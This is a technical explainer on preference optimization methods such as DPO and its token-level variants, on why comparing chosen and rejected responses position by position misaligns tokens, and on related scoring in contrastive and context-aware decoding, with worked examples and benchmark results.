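# Comparing Chosen and Rejected Responses Position by Position

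## Preference pairs, token scores and same-index comparison

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two answers to it, and a label recording which answer a person or another model judged better. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. These methods are part of the wider field of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the field's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

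A preference label applies to a whole response, but a language model generates that response one token at a time. Several methods therefore try to apply the preference to individual tokens. Some do this by position, comparing the fifth token of the chosen response with the fifth token of the rejected one. Whether those two tokens are related depends on how closely the responses match in length, order and structure.

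### Tokens and prefixes

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Different models use different tokenizers. *SharedSAE* (2026), which matches the tokens of several models, gives the example of "1989", a single token for one model and "198" plus "9" for another.

To write a response, the model takes the prompt and all the response tokens produced so far, which together form the prefix, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It picks one, adds it to the prefix and repeats. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^t$ for the response token at position $t$, and $y^{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. The probability that a model $\pi$ gives to a whole response $y$ of length $|y|$ is the product of these next-token probabilities:

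$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})$$

Multiplying hundreds of small probabilities is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.36. Their log-probabilities are about −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model assigned to the token.

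Every factor in the product depends on its own prefix, so changing one early token changes the prefix of every later token, even where those tokens stay the same.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a set-up in which a model already trained on good examples writes two answers to a prompt, and human labellers pick the one they prefer. The preferred answer is the chosen response $y_c$ and the other is the rejected response $y_r$. A reward model, a network that outputs a quality score for an answer, can take the labellers' place. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) had their model write five or ten answers per prompt, depending on the data set, scored them with a reward model, and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring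 answers as the pair. Neither procedure ensures that the two answers line up position by position.

Turning such labels into a training signal takes a model of how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

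$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88.

The older route from here had two stages. Developers fitted a reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high reward, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of where it began. That frozen copy is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) folds the two stages into one. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the known solution to the penalized problem: the best model takes the reference model's probability for each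 answer, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divides by a normalizing constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model. The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute. It depends on the prompt alone, though, and both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can supply. The model in training, $\pi_\theta$, then takes the place of $\pi^*$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model:

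$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_c) - \rho(y_r)]\big)$$

When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly.

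The margin is the difference between the two log-ratios, and the loss depends only on this margin. Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that the loss can therefore fall even if the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster.

### From the whole response to its tokens

Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the log-ratio is one too. Call each term a token score. If the model in training gives token $t$ a probability of $p_\theta^t$ after its prefix, and the reference model gives it $p_{\text{ref}}^t$, the score is

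$$s^t = \log \frac{p_\theta^t}{p_{\text{ref}}^t}$$

A token that the trained model finds twice as likely as the reference model does, given the same prefix, scores about +0.69. One that it finds half as likely scores −0.69. The DPO margin is then

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{|y_c|} s_c^i \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{|y_r|} s_r^j$$

The two sums have separate counters, $i$ and $j$, and each runs to the end of its own response. DPO compares two totals. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) also shows this by deriving the same loss token by token.

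Same-index comparison takes the difference between the two responses' token scores, $s_c^t - s_r^t$, at each position $t = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ and treats each difference as a separate comparison. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss of this kind that stops at the end of the shorter response.

Li and colleagues use a notation that covers this case and many others. They give each pair of a chosen token $i$ and a rejected token $j$ a weight $\Gamma_{i,j}$, then add up the weighted differences $\Gamma_{i,j}(s_c^i - s_r^j)$. The weights form a pairing matrix, with a row for each chosen token and a column for each rejected one. Same-index comparison puts ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

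### A shift of one word

Suppose the chosen response is "the answer is 12" and the rejected response is "so the answer is 12", with one token per word. The two responses share four words in the same order, but no index holds the same word in both. The scores below are invented, and each shared word has the same score in both responses.

| Index | Chosen token | Score | Rejected token | Score | Difference |
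|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.1 | so | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | answer | 0.0 | the | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | is | 0.0 | answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.9 | is | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | (none) | | 12 | 0.9 | |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.8 | |

The DPO margin is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, and all of it comes from "so", the only word the responses do not share. The same-index differences over the first four positions add up to 1.1. Most of that comes from index 4, where "12" is compared with "is", although both responses give the same number.

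The gap between 1.1 and 0.2 is the 0.9 of the rejected response's last token, which is dropped because it has no partner. If the loss kept that token and only added, the pairing would make no difference, since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The pairing matters when a method discards the tail, weights positions differently, or applies a nonlinear function such as $\sigma$ to each difference before adding. In a real model, the shared words would also have slightly different scores in the two responses, because each one follows an extra "so" in the rejected response.

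The same fault occurs outside preference training, even when both sides contain the same text. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher, and a distillation method called ULD matches the two models' tokens by position. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) gives the example of a one-sentence refusal that mentions ammonium nitrate. The teacher's tokenizer keeps "ammonium" whole, while the student's splits it into "ammon" and "ium". From that word on, every pair covers different text, and the student's last tokens are left unpaired. Another method, GOLD, avoids the problem by first grouping the tokens that cover the same stretch of text. This grouping relies on the text being identical on both sides, which is not true of a preference pair, where a single tokenizer splits two different texts.

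### What breaks the match

An inserted or deleted word disrupts same-index comparison the least. It shifts every later token by the same number of positions, so shifting one response by that number realigns the two until the next insertion or deletion.

Reordered steps are harder to align. Suppose two solutions add up a shopping bill, one starting with the apples and the other with the pears. They may contain nearly the same sentences, but lining them up requires shifting the sentences about apples in one direction and those about pears in the other. Even very short responses can have a similar problem. Li and colleagues use an example pair in which the chosen response begins "The capital of France is Paris" and the rejected one "France's big city? That's Paris, I guess." France moves from the fourth word to the first, while Paris moves only from the sixth to the fifth.

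Differences in format misalign the responses further. The same content can be written as a paragraph, a numbered list or a block of code, and the list numbers, line breaks and brackets are tokens that take up positions. Differences in length leave the end of the longer response without a same-index counterpart. For example, if the responses have 80 and 200 tokens, the last 120 tokens of the longer one have nothing to be compared with, regardless of their content.

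Two responses can also use different reasoning. To find how many legs three dogs have, one may multiply three by four and the other may count up 4, 8, 12. Both arrive at 12, but no token in the multiplication clearly corresponds to the "8" in the count. Many of the tokens have no counterpart in the other response, so the difficulty goes beyond finding the right match for each one.

It therefore matters which methods pair tokens by index, and a method's name is not a reliable way to tell. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty computed at every token, but its loss still subtracts one response's total from the other's. For methods that do pair by index, it remains unclear how the pairing affects the trained model, including whether it adds noise, whether some correction can compensate for the mismatch, and whether a reported improvement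 is even partly due to position.

### AlpacaEval 2 and the length-controlled win rate

Much of the evidence on that question comes from scores on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. It has 805 instructions chosen to resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a model identical to the baseline would get 50%.

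The judge favours long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model itself to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a statistical correction. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which models are competing, how much their answers differ in length, and how hard the instruction is for the baseline. Then they set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate from the other two:

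$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

In this formula, $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the general strengths of the tested model and the baseline, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ are how strongly that difficulty affects each model. The result is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the tested model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

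With the correction, the baseline's win rate varied less between concise and detailed answers, ranging only from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's ordering of models also moved closer to human preferences. Its rank correlation with the ordering from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length-controlled win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) took a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits and varied only the length it was told to aim for. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. So when two training methods produce answers of different lengths, a lead of two or three points on this measure is weak evidence that one of them taught the model more.

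## The view that only whole-response totals can be compared

The strictest view is that a training method may compare only the total scores of the two responses, because a preference label applies only to complete responses. The best argument for this view comes from *From r to Q*, in which Rafailov and colleagues show that part of each token's score disappears when a response's scores are added up, but remains in the difference between the two responses' scores at the same position.

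### What a token score contains

Rafailov and colleagues treat writing as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices, in which the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. Each token can receive a reward $r^t$, and the reward of a response, $R(y)$, is the sum of its token rewards. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to these sums. Every response ends with an end-of-text token, after which there is no further reward.

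Some prefixes are more valuable than others. The value $V^t$ of the prefix before token $t$ is the expected reward from that point on under the best model, minus the expected penalty for diverging from the reference model. $V^1$ is the value of the prompt alone, and the value after the last token is zero.

As in the original derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies the reference probability by an exponential, but now at every token and with the future included in the exponent. With $p_{\text{best}}^t$ and $p_{\text{ref}}^t$ for the probabilities that the best model and the reference model give token $t$ after its prefix, the relation is

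$$p_{\text{best}}^t = p_{\text{ref}}^t\; e^{(r^t + V^{t+1} - V^t)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives the token score of the best model, scaled by $\beta$:

$$\beta s^t = r^t + V^{t+1} - V^t$$

A token's score is thus its own reward plus the change it makes to the expected later reward. A token that receives no reward can still score highly because it makes a good ending more likely. The score can also be close to zero despite a large reward, if the prefix had already made that reward almost certain.

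The equation describes the best model for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that any language model is the best model for some reward. The equation therefore holds throughout training if the model's implied reward replaces the true one, even though a half-trained model is not the best one for whatever the labellers had in mind.

Now add the scores over a whole response. Each intermediate value appears twice, once with a plus sign as the value after a token and once with a minus sign as the value before the next. They all cancel, and only the two ends remain:

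$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} s^t = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} r^t + V^{|y|+1} - V^1 = R(y) - V^1$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so $V^1$ is the same for both and disappears from the margin:

$$\beta M = R(y_c) - R(y_r)$$

The responses can have any length and wording, as long as they start from the same prompt and each reach an end-of-text token. If a length limit cuts a response off before that token, the value of its last prefix stays in the sum.

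### What remains at a single index

At one index the cancellation has no chance to happen. Subtracting the rejected token's score from the chosen token's score gives

$$\beta(s_c^t - s_r^t) = (r_c^t - r_r^t) + (V_c^{t+1} - V_r^{t+1}) - (V_c^t - V_r^t)$$

The last bracket is the head start that one prefix already had over the other. If the two prefixes are identical, the head start is zero, and the rest is a fair comparison of the two next tokens and their prospects. If the prefixes differ, the head start generally stays in the difference, although neither token caused it.

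The invented example below has $\beta = 1$ and a prompt with a value of 1.0. Across both responses, only the last token of the chosen one receives a reward.

| Index | Chosen: reward | Chosen: value before | Chosen: score | Rejected: reward | Rejected: value before | Rejected: score | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
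| 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | | 1.0 | 0 | | −1.0 | 2.0 |

The totals differ by 2.0, the same as the difference in reward. At index 3 the rewards also differ by 2, but the scores differ by only 0.9 because the chosen prefix was already worth 1.1 more than the rejected one. That 1.1 difference appears at index 1, where neither token receives a reward.

These shifts cancel in a full sum, but not in a method that treats each index separately or stops at the end of the shorter response. Stopping early leaves the value of the longer response's unfinished prefix in the sum, so the method uses the model's estimate of the reward for the remaining tokens instead of their actual reward. Nguyen and colleagues, who compare by index, acknowledge the leftover prefix terms and try to correct for them.

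### When the pairing has no effect

Perhaps a better pairing than the same-index one would help. Whether it can depends on where the method applies its loss. Multiplying out the weighted sum that Li and colleagues build from the pairing matrix separates the two responses:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \Gamma_{i,j}\,(s_c^i - s_r^j) = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j \Gamma_{i,j}\Big) s_c^i - \sum_j \Big(\sum_i \Gamma_{i,j}\Big) s_r^j$$

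The first bracket is the total of row $i$, and the second is the total of column $j$, so the margin depends on the matrix only through these totals. Two matrices with the same row and column totals give the same margin, even if they match the tokens differently. If the loss applies once to that margin, they also give the same gradient. OTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, works this way. It matches tokens by meaning, but the matches affect training only through the weight each token receives.

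The row totals of a pairing matrix must have the same sum as its column totals, since both sums include every entry. DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so a chosen response of 80 tokens has a total weight of 80 and a rejected response of 200 tokens has a total weight of 200. No pairing matrix can reproduce these unequal totals, so DPO is not a comparison of token pairs under any matching when the responses differ in length.

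A small case shows what changes when the loss goes inside the sum. Let the chosen tokens score 2, 0 and 1, and the rejected tokens 0, 1 and −1. The totals are 3 and 0, so the margin is 3, and the differences in every one-to-one pairing add up to 3. With $\beta = 1$, a single logistic loss on that margin is 0.05 whichever pairing produced it. Applying the logistic loss $-\log\sigma(z)$ to each pair's difference $z$ and then adding gives other results:

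| Chosen tokens 1, 2, 3 paired with rejected tokens | Differences | Sum of differences | Sum of the three losses | Share of the gradient on each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (same index) | 2, −1, 2 | 3 | 1.57 | 12%, 75%, 12% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.94 | 33% each |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, −1, 1 | 3 | 1.68 | 5%, 70%, 26% |

The gradient shares come from the slope of the logistic loss, whose size $\sigma(-z)$ is 0.73 for a difference of −1 and 0.12 for a difference of 2. Same-index pairing therefore puts three quarters of the update on the second pair, pushing the second chosen token up and the second rejected token down about six times as hard as their neighbours. If those two tokens are unrelated, most of the training signal from this example comes from a pair matched only by position. Under the pairing in the second row, the push on the same rejected token falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

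That second row also has the lowest loss of the six possible pairings, because a convex function such as the logistic loss is smallest when a fixed sum is spread evenly. A method that can choose its own pairing could therefore reduce its loss from 1.57 to 0.94 without changing any token's probability, so a lower pairwise loss is not in itself evidence of a better model or a better alignment.

### Identical openings

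The chosen and rejected responses often begin with the same words. Each token in this shared opening has the same prefix in both responses, so it has the same score, adds equally to both totals, and cancels out of the margin. This is true for any model parameters, so the shared opening also contributes nothing to the DPO gradient.

Identical words that come after the first difference between two responses may not cancel. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in its analysis of DPO's gradient, where the responses are structured records in JSON, a text format for data. Suppose two records are identical except that one labels a phrase "Method" and the other "Task". Everything before the label cancels exactly. The quotation marks, brackets and field names after it are the same in both records, but they follow different prefixes, so their scores can differ and the model can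 receive an update on them.

Same-index comparison handles the shared opening equally well. Each difference there is always zero, so it adds a constant to the loss and nothing to the gradient. The first token at which the responses diverge also has the same prefix on both sides. The problem starts with the next token, because from there on the prefixes differ.

### TDPO and TGDPO

Two methods described as "token-level" are consistent with this view, because both add up weighted or adjusted scores within each response before subtracting one total from the other. They handle the prefixes differently from *From r to Q*.

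TDPO is the method of Zeng and colleagues. Its value function counts the reward to be expected if the reference model, rather than the best model, writes the rest of the response. At each prefix, training improves the next token by that standard, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model at that token. The solution contains a normalizing constant $Z^t$ for every prefix:

$$\beta s^t = r^t + V_{\text{ref}}^{t+1} - \beta \log Z^t$$

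Zeng and colleagues point out that DPO's trick no longer works here: the two responses pass through different prefixes, so their constants differ and do not cancel across the pair. The terms do not telescope within a response either, because $\beta \log Z^t$ is larger than $V_{\text{ref}}^t$ wherever the model has moved from the reference. The gap between them has a known size, however. It is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model to the best model at that prefix, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant can thus give way to something computable. With $K(y)$ for the sum of these divergences over a response, the loss becomes

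$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta[\rho(y_c) + K(y_c)] - \beta[\rho(y_r) + K(y_r)]\big)$$

At any prefix, the average token score over the tokens that the reference model would produce is minus the KL divergence there, so adding the divergence makes that average zero. A second version, TDPO₂, multiplies the difference between the two $K$ terms by a factor $\alpha$ and blocks the gradient through the chosen response's term.

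Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. TDPO₂ reached an alignment accuracy of 67.3%, against 59.4% for DPO, and its answers were more varied, with an entropy of 4.9 against 3.2. But when Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested TDPO on Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in *TGDPO*, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was within one point of DPO's in all four main set-ups, sometimes above and sometimes below. However, they set the scale of the KL term to 0.01, while Zeng and colleagues used 0.5. If the two settings refer to the same factor, Zhu and colleagues tested something very close to plain DPO, and their result provides little evidence about the stronger penalty.

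TGDPO, their own method, lets $\beta$ vary from token to token. It multiplies $\beta$ by a positive weight $f^t$, which depends on a reward that an existing model assigns to the token. Zhu and colleagues solve for each token as a problem of its own, with no value for what comes after:

$$r^t = \beta f^t s^t + \beta f^t \log Z^t$$

Summing within each response and subtracting gives a weighted margin plus a leftover $\delta$, the difference between the two responses' weighted sums of $\log Z^t$. Nobody can compute $\delta$ in practice. The three derivations leave different remainders:

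| Derivation | What counts as the future of a token | Left in the margin after summing |
|---|---|---|
| *From r to Q* | Value under the best model | Nothing |
| TDPO | Value under the reference model | A difference of KL sums, kept in the loss |
| TGDPO | Nothing | A difference of weighted $\log Z^t$ sums, dropped from the loss |

Zhu and colleagues use a theorem to justify dropping the leftover term $\delta$ from $\sigma(\varphi + \delta)$, where $\varphi$ is the weighted margin. Since $\delta$ does not depend on the model in training and $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, $\sigma(\varphi + \delta)$ and $\sigma(\varphi)$ have the same maxima and the same uphill directions.

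This is correct for one preference pair. But training averages the loss over thousands of pairs, and $\delta$ differs from pair to pair. If two pairs both have $\varphi = 0$, dropping the leftover $\delta$ gives each a gradient weight of 0.5. If the first pair has $\delta = 2$, though, its weight should be $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12, which changes the direction of the combined update. Dropping $\delta$ therefore changes how much each pair counts, and so changes the trained model.

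Zhu and colleagues use their theorem to derive R-DPO, which adds a multiple of the length difference to DPO's margin. This term is a constant for each pair, since it also doesn't depend on the model, so by the theorem's logic it should make no difference. But when Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with such a length term, its answers were 15% shorter than those of plain DPO, and its raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 27.5% to 22.5%.

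Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) also weight tokens within each response in *Se-DPO*, and their method has the same leftover term. They call their loss an approximation, which seems the more accurate description of TGDPO too.

In practice, TGDPO takes its token rewards $\hat r^t$ from a model already trained with DPO. It weights chosen tokens by $1 + \alpha \hat r^t$ and rejected tokens by $1 - \alpha \hat r^t$, so tokens the earlier model favoured count more in the chosen response and less in the rejected one. As a side effect, identical openings no longer cancel. A shared token with a positive $\hat r^t$ has a larger weight on the chosen side, and the remaining term, $2\alpha \hat r^t s^t$, raises its probability, although the label gives no reason to prefer a token that both responses contain.

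TGDPO still had a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate than DPO in all four main set-ups, by 1.7 to 6.2 points. The gap grew with long training. When Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. These win rates aren't corrected for length, and TGDPO benefits from a complete earlier round of DPO. The comparison shows that token weights can help without pairing tokens across responses, but it doesn't show that dropping the constants was harmless.

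### The cost: which tokens earned the preference

Comparing totals is safe because it requires few assumptions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes DPO as rewarding the whole response and leaving the credit for individual tokens implicit. The DPO loss multiplies the gradient of every token in a pair by the same factor, $\sigma(-\beta M)$, whether the token is a wrong number or a comma.

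Fodeh and colleagues describe two consequences for their JSON records, in which a few tokens determine whether an answer is right. In what they call gradient dilution, much of the update goes to brackets and field names. In what they call preferred-token erosion, a correct but rare label in the chosen response can become less likely even as the margin grows.

Even an unlimited number of labels cannot determine which token earned the reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that two token rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best model if they differ only by a shift of the form $\Phi(\text{next prefix}) - \Phi(\text{current prefix})$, for any function $\Phi$ that is zero at the end of a response. In the three-token example, the reward of 2 could move from the last chosen token to the first, with matching changes to the rewards for other ways of continuing from there. Every response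 would keep its total up to a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. Every token would also keep its score, so the scores cannot be used to determine which of the two tokens earned the reward either.

Token scores can still show where the prospects of a response changed. Rafailov and colleagues give an example from a model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. The poster had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary so that it mentioned an offer of 250,000 and a management position. The token scores changed at both errors and little elsewhere. The model had apparently learned something about individual words from whole-response labels, presumably because the same kinds of error recur across many pairs. But the evidence is a handful of hand-picked summaries, and Rafailov and colleagues call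 for a larger study.

Other observations are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compares DPO with a variant, DPO-BMC, on a question about rearranging numbers. DPO-BMC gave higher scores to the decisive words, "descending order", and penalized the wrong tokens in the losing answer more precisely than DPO did. On held-out pairs, however, the two models' totals agreed with the preference label almost equally often, 73.6% for DPO-BMC and 72.2% for DPO. Two models can therefore rank whole answers about equally well and still distribute credit differently within them.

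The distribution also changes during training. Zhao and colleagues compared the fifth of tokens that their method weighted most heavily early in training with the most heavily weighted fifth at the end. Only 33.6% of the tokens were in both groups, where chance would give 20%. They infer that weights fixed in advance become outdated, and their method recomputes them at every step from the current token scores and the reference model's uncertainty. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 40.8% to 50.6%. The same model's score fell from 8.2 to 6.9 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that a judge model scores out of ten.

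## Comparing from a shared prefix: contrastive decoding, model comparison and branched pairs

Pairing scores by index makes sense when both scores follow the same text. In the equations of Rafailov and colleagues, the better prefix's head start distorts a same-index difference, and identical prefixes have no head start. Two models, or one model with two prompts, can score the same response token by token. Alternatively, one model can write two continuations of the same prefix, but then the match is exact only for the first token of each continuation and weakens after that.

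### Contrastive decoding

Decoding is the step that turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, which tends to make long texts repetitive. Random sampling avoids the repetition, but one unlucky draw can take the text off topic. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing a large model, the expert, with the smallest model in the same family, the amateur. Small models produce repetitive and off-topic text even more often than large ones. A token that gets a much higher probability from the expert than from the amateur is therefore less likely to repeat earlier text or lead off topic.

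The score of a candidate token $v$ is the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's:

$$c(v) = \log p_{\text{exp}}(v \mid x, y^{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ama}}(v \mid x, y^{<t})$$

Only candidates that the expert itself finds plausible are eligible. With a cut-off $\alpha$, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues set to 0.1, a candidate must satisfy

$$p_{\text{exp}}(v \mid x, y^{<t}) \ge \alpha \max_w p_{\text{exp}}(w \mid x, y^{<t})$$

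Here are three candidates with invented probabilities:

| Candidate | Expert | Amateur | Score | Passes the cut-off of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 | Yes |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.79 | Yes |
| C | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | No |

The expert's highest probability is 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Greedy decoding would pick A. The score alone would pick C, but C's probability under the expert is 0.01, which is below the cut-off, so the method picks B.

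The ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. In one example from Li, Holtzman and colleagues, "1961" was a good next word, but the nonsense token "NetMessage" got the highest score because its probability was about 3 in a billion under the expert and far lower under the amateur. The cut-off excludes such tokens. It also ensures that easy tokens are still chosen. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is almost zero, but no other candidate passes the cut-off.

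The positions align by construction because the method picks one token at each step and appends it to both models' prefixes. At index $t$, the two models therefore score the same candidates after the same generated text. The score has the same form as a token score in DPO, with the expert in place of the trained model and the amateur in place of the reference model. The sum of the scores over a response equals the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that response. Each log-probability is a sum with one term per token, so there is no unmatched tail.

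Later methods mostly keep the expert's own preference and add the contrast to it with a strength $\lambda$. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) uses this version as its general definition:

$$\log p_{\text{exp}}(v) + \lambda\,\big[\log p_{\text{exp}}(v) - \log p_{\text{ama}}(v)\big]$$

In the example above, A ranks above B until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.33. Without the cut-off, which excludes C, C would rank above B only when $\lambda$ exceeded 1.2.

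### Gains and losses in text

Li, Holtzman and colleagues gave their models the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories, and had them continue for 256 tokens. Human judges chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a common form of random sampling, for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. On MAUVE, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 of how closely generated text resembles human text, the 13-billion-parameter OPT model scored 0.91 on Wikipedia prompts with contrastive decoding and 0.08 with greedy decoding. Removing the cut-off from a GPT-2 set-up lowered the MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01.

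The amateur has to be weaker than the expert but make similar errors. A model contrasted with itself produced repetitive text, and an amateur that predicted each word from only the previous two made too many errors that the expert does not share. Contrastive decoding also failed at summarization, where a small model's most likely outputs are already good. Penalizing them made the summaries worse than using no amateur.

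Contrastive decoding also had mixed results on mathematics problems. In *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, O'Brien and Lewis (2023) used the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the expert and a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the amateur. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 51.0% to 57.7% at a strength of 0.25, but fell to 44.6% at a strength of 1. A 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered accuracy. Contrastive decoding lowered accuracy on two tests of factual recall, from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA.

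The cut-off alone also removes unlikely tokens, so the gains may not come from the contrast. O'Brien and Lewis tested this with self-consistency, which samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. With 20 samples, the full method raised accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0%. The cut-off alone helped when they sampled a single solution, but brought no benefit as the number of samples grew.

### Different prompts, one response

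The two sides can also be the same model with different prompts. In *context-aware decoding*, one copy of the prompt contains a source passage and the other leaves it out. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of asking how many World Cups Argentina has won. A passage lists 1978, 1986 and 2022, but a model trained on older text still answers "Two". Their remedy raises the tokens that become more likely when the passage is present. With $c$ for the passage and $z$ for the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, they sample the next token from

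$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\lambda)\, z(v \mid c, x, y^{<t}) - \lambda\, z(v \mid x, y^{<t})\big]$$

The full prefixes now differ because one contains the passage, which moves every response token to a later position. But the index counts only response tokens, and both copies contain the same response so far. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how the passage affects one token choice. The passage is a deliberate difference between the prefixes, unlike the accidental differences between two separately written answers.

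On NQ-Swap, where the researchers replaced the answer in each passage with another name, the method raised exact-match accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. It also raised a measure of factual consistency in news summaries from 76.8 to 87.8. The exception was FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, whose 11-billion-parameter version fell from 85.5% to 82.5% accuracy on the unaltered passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's earlier training on that data set.

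Newer models show a similar loss, so the explanation may be more general. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points over ordinary sampling when the passage contradicted the model's memory, and lost 2.1 points when it did not. Doubling the method's strength increased the loss to 7.7 points.

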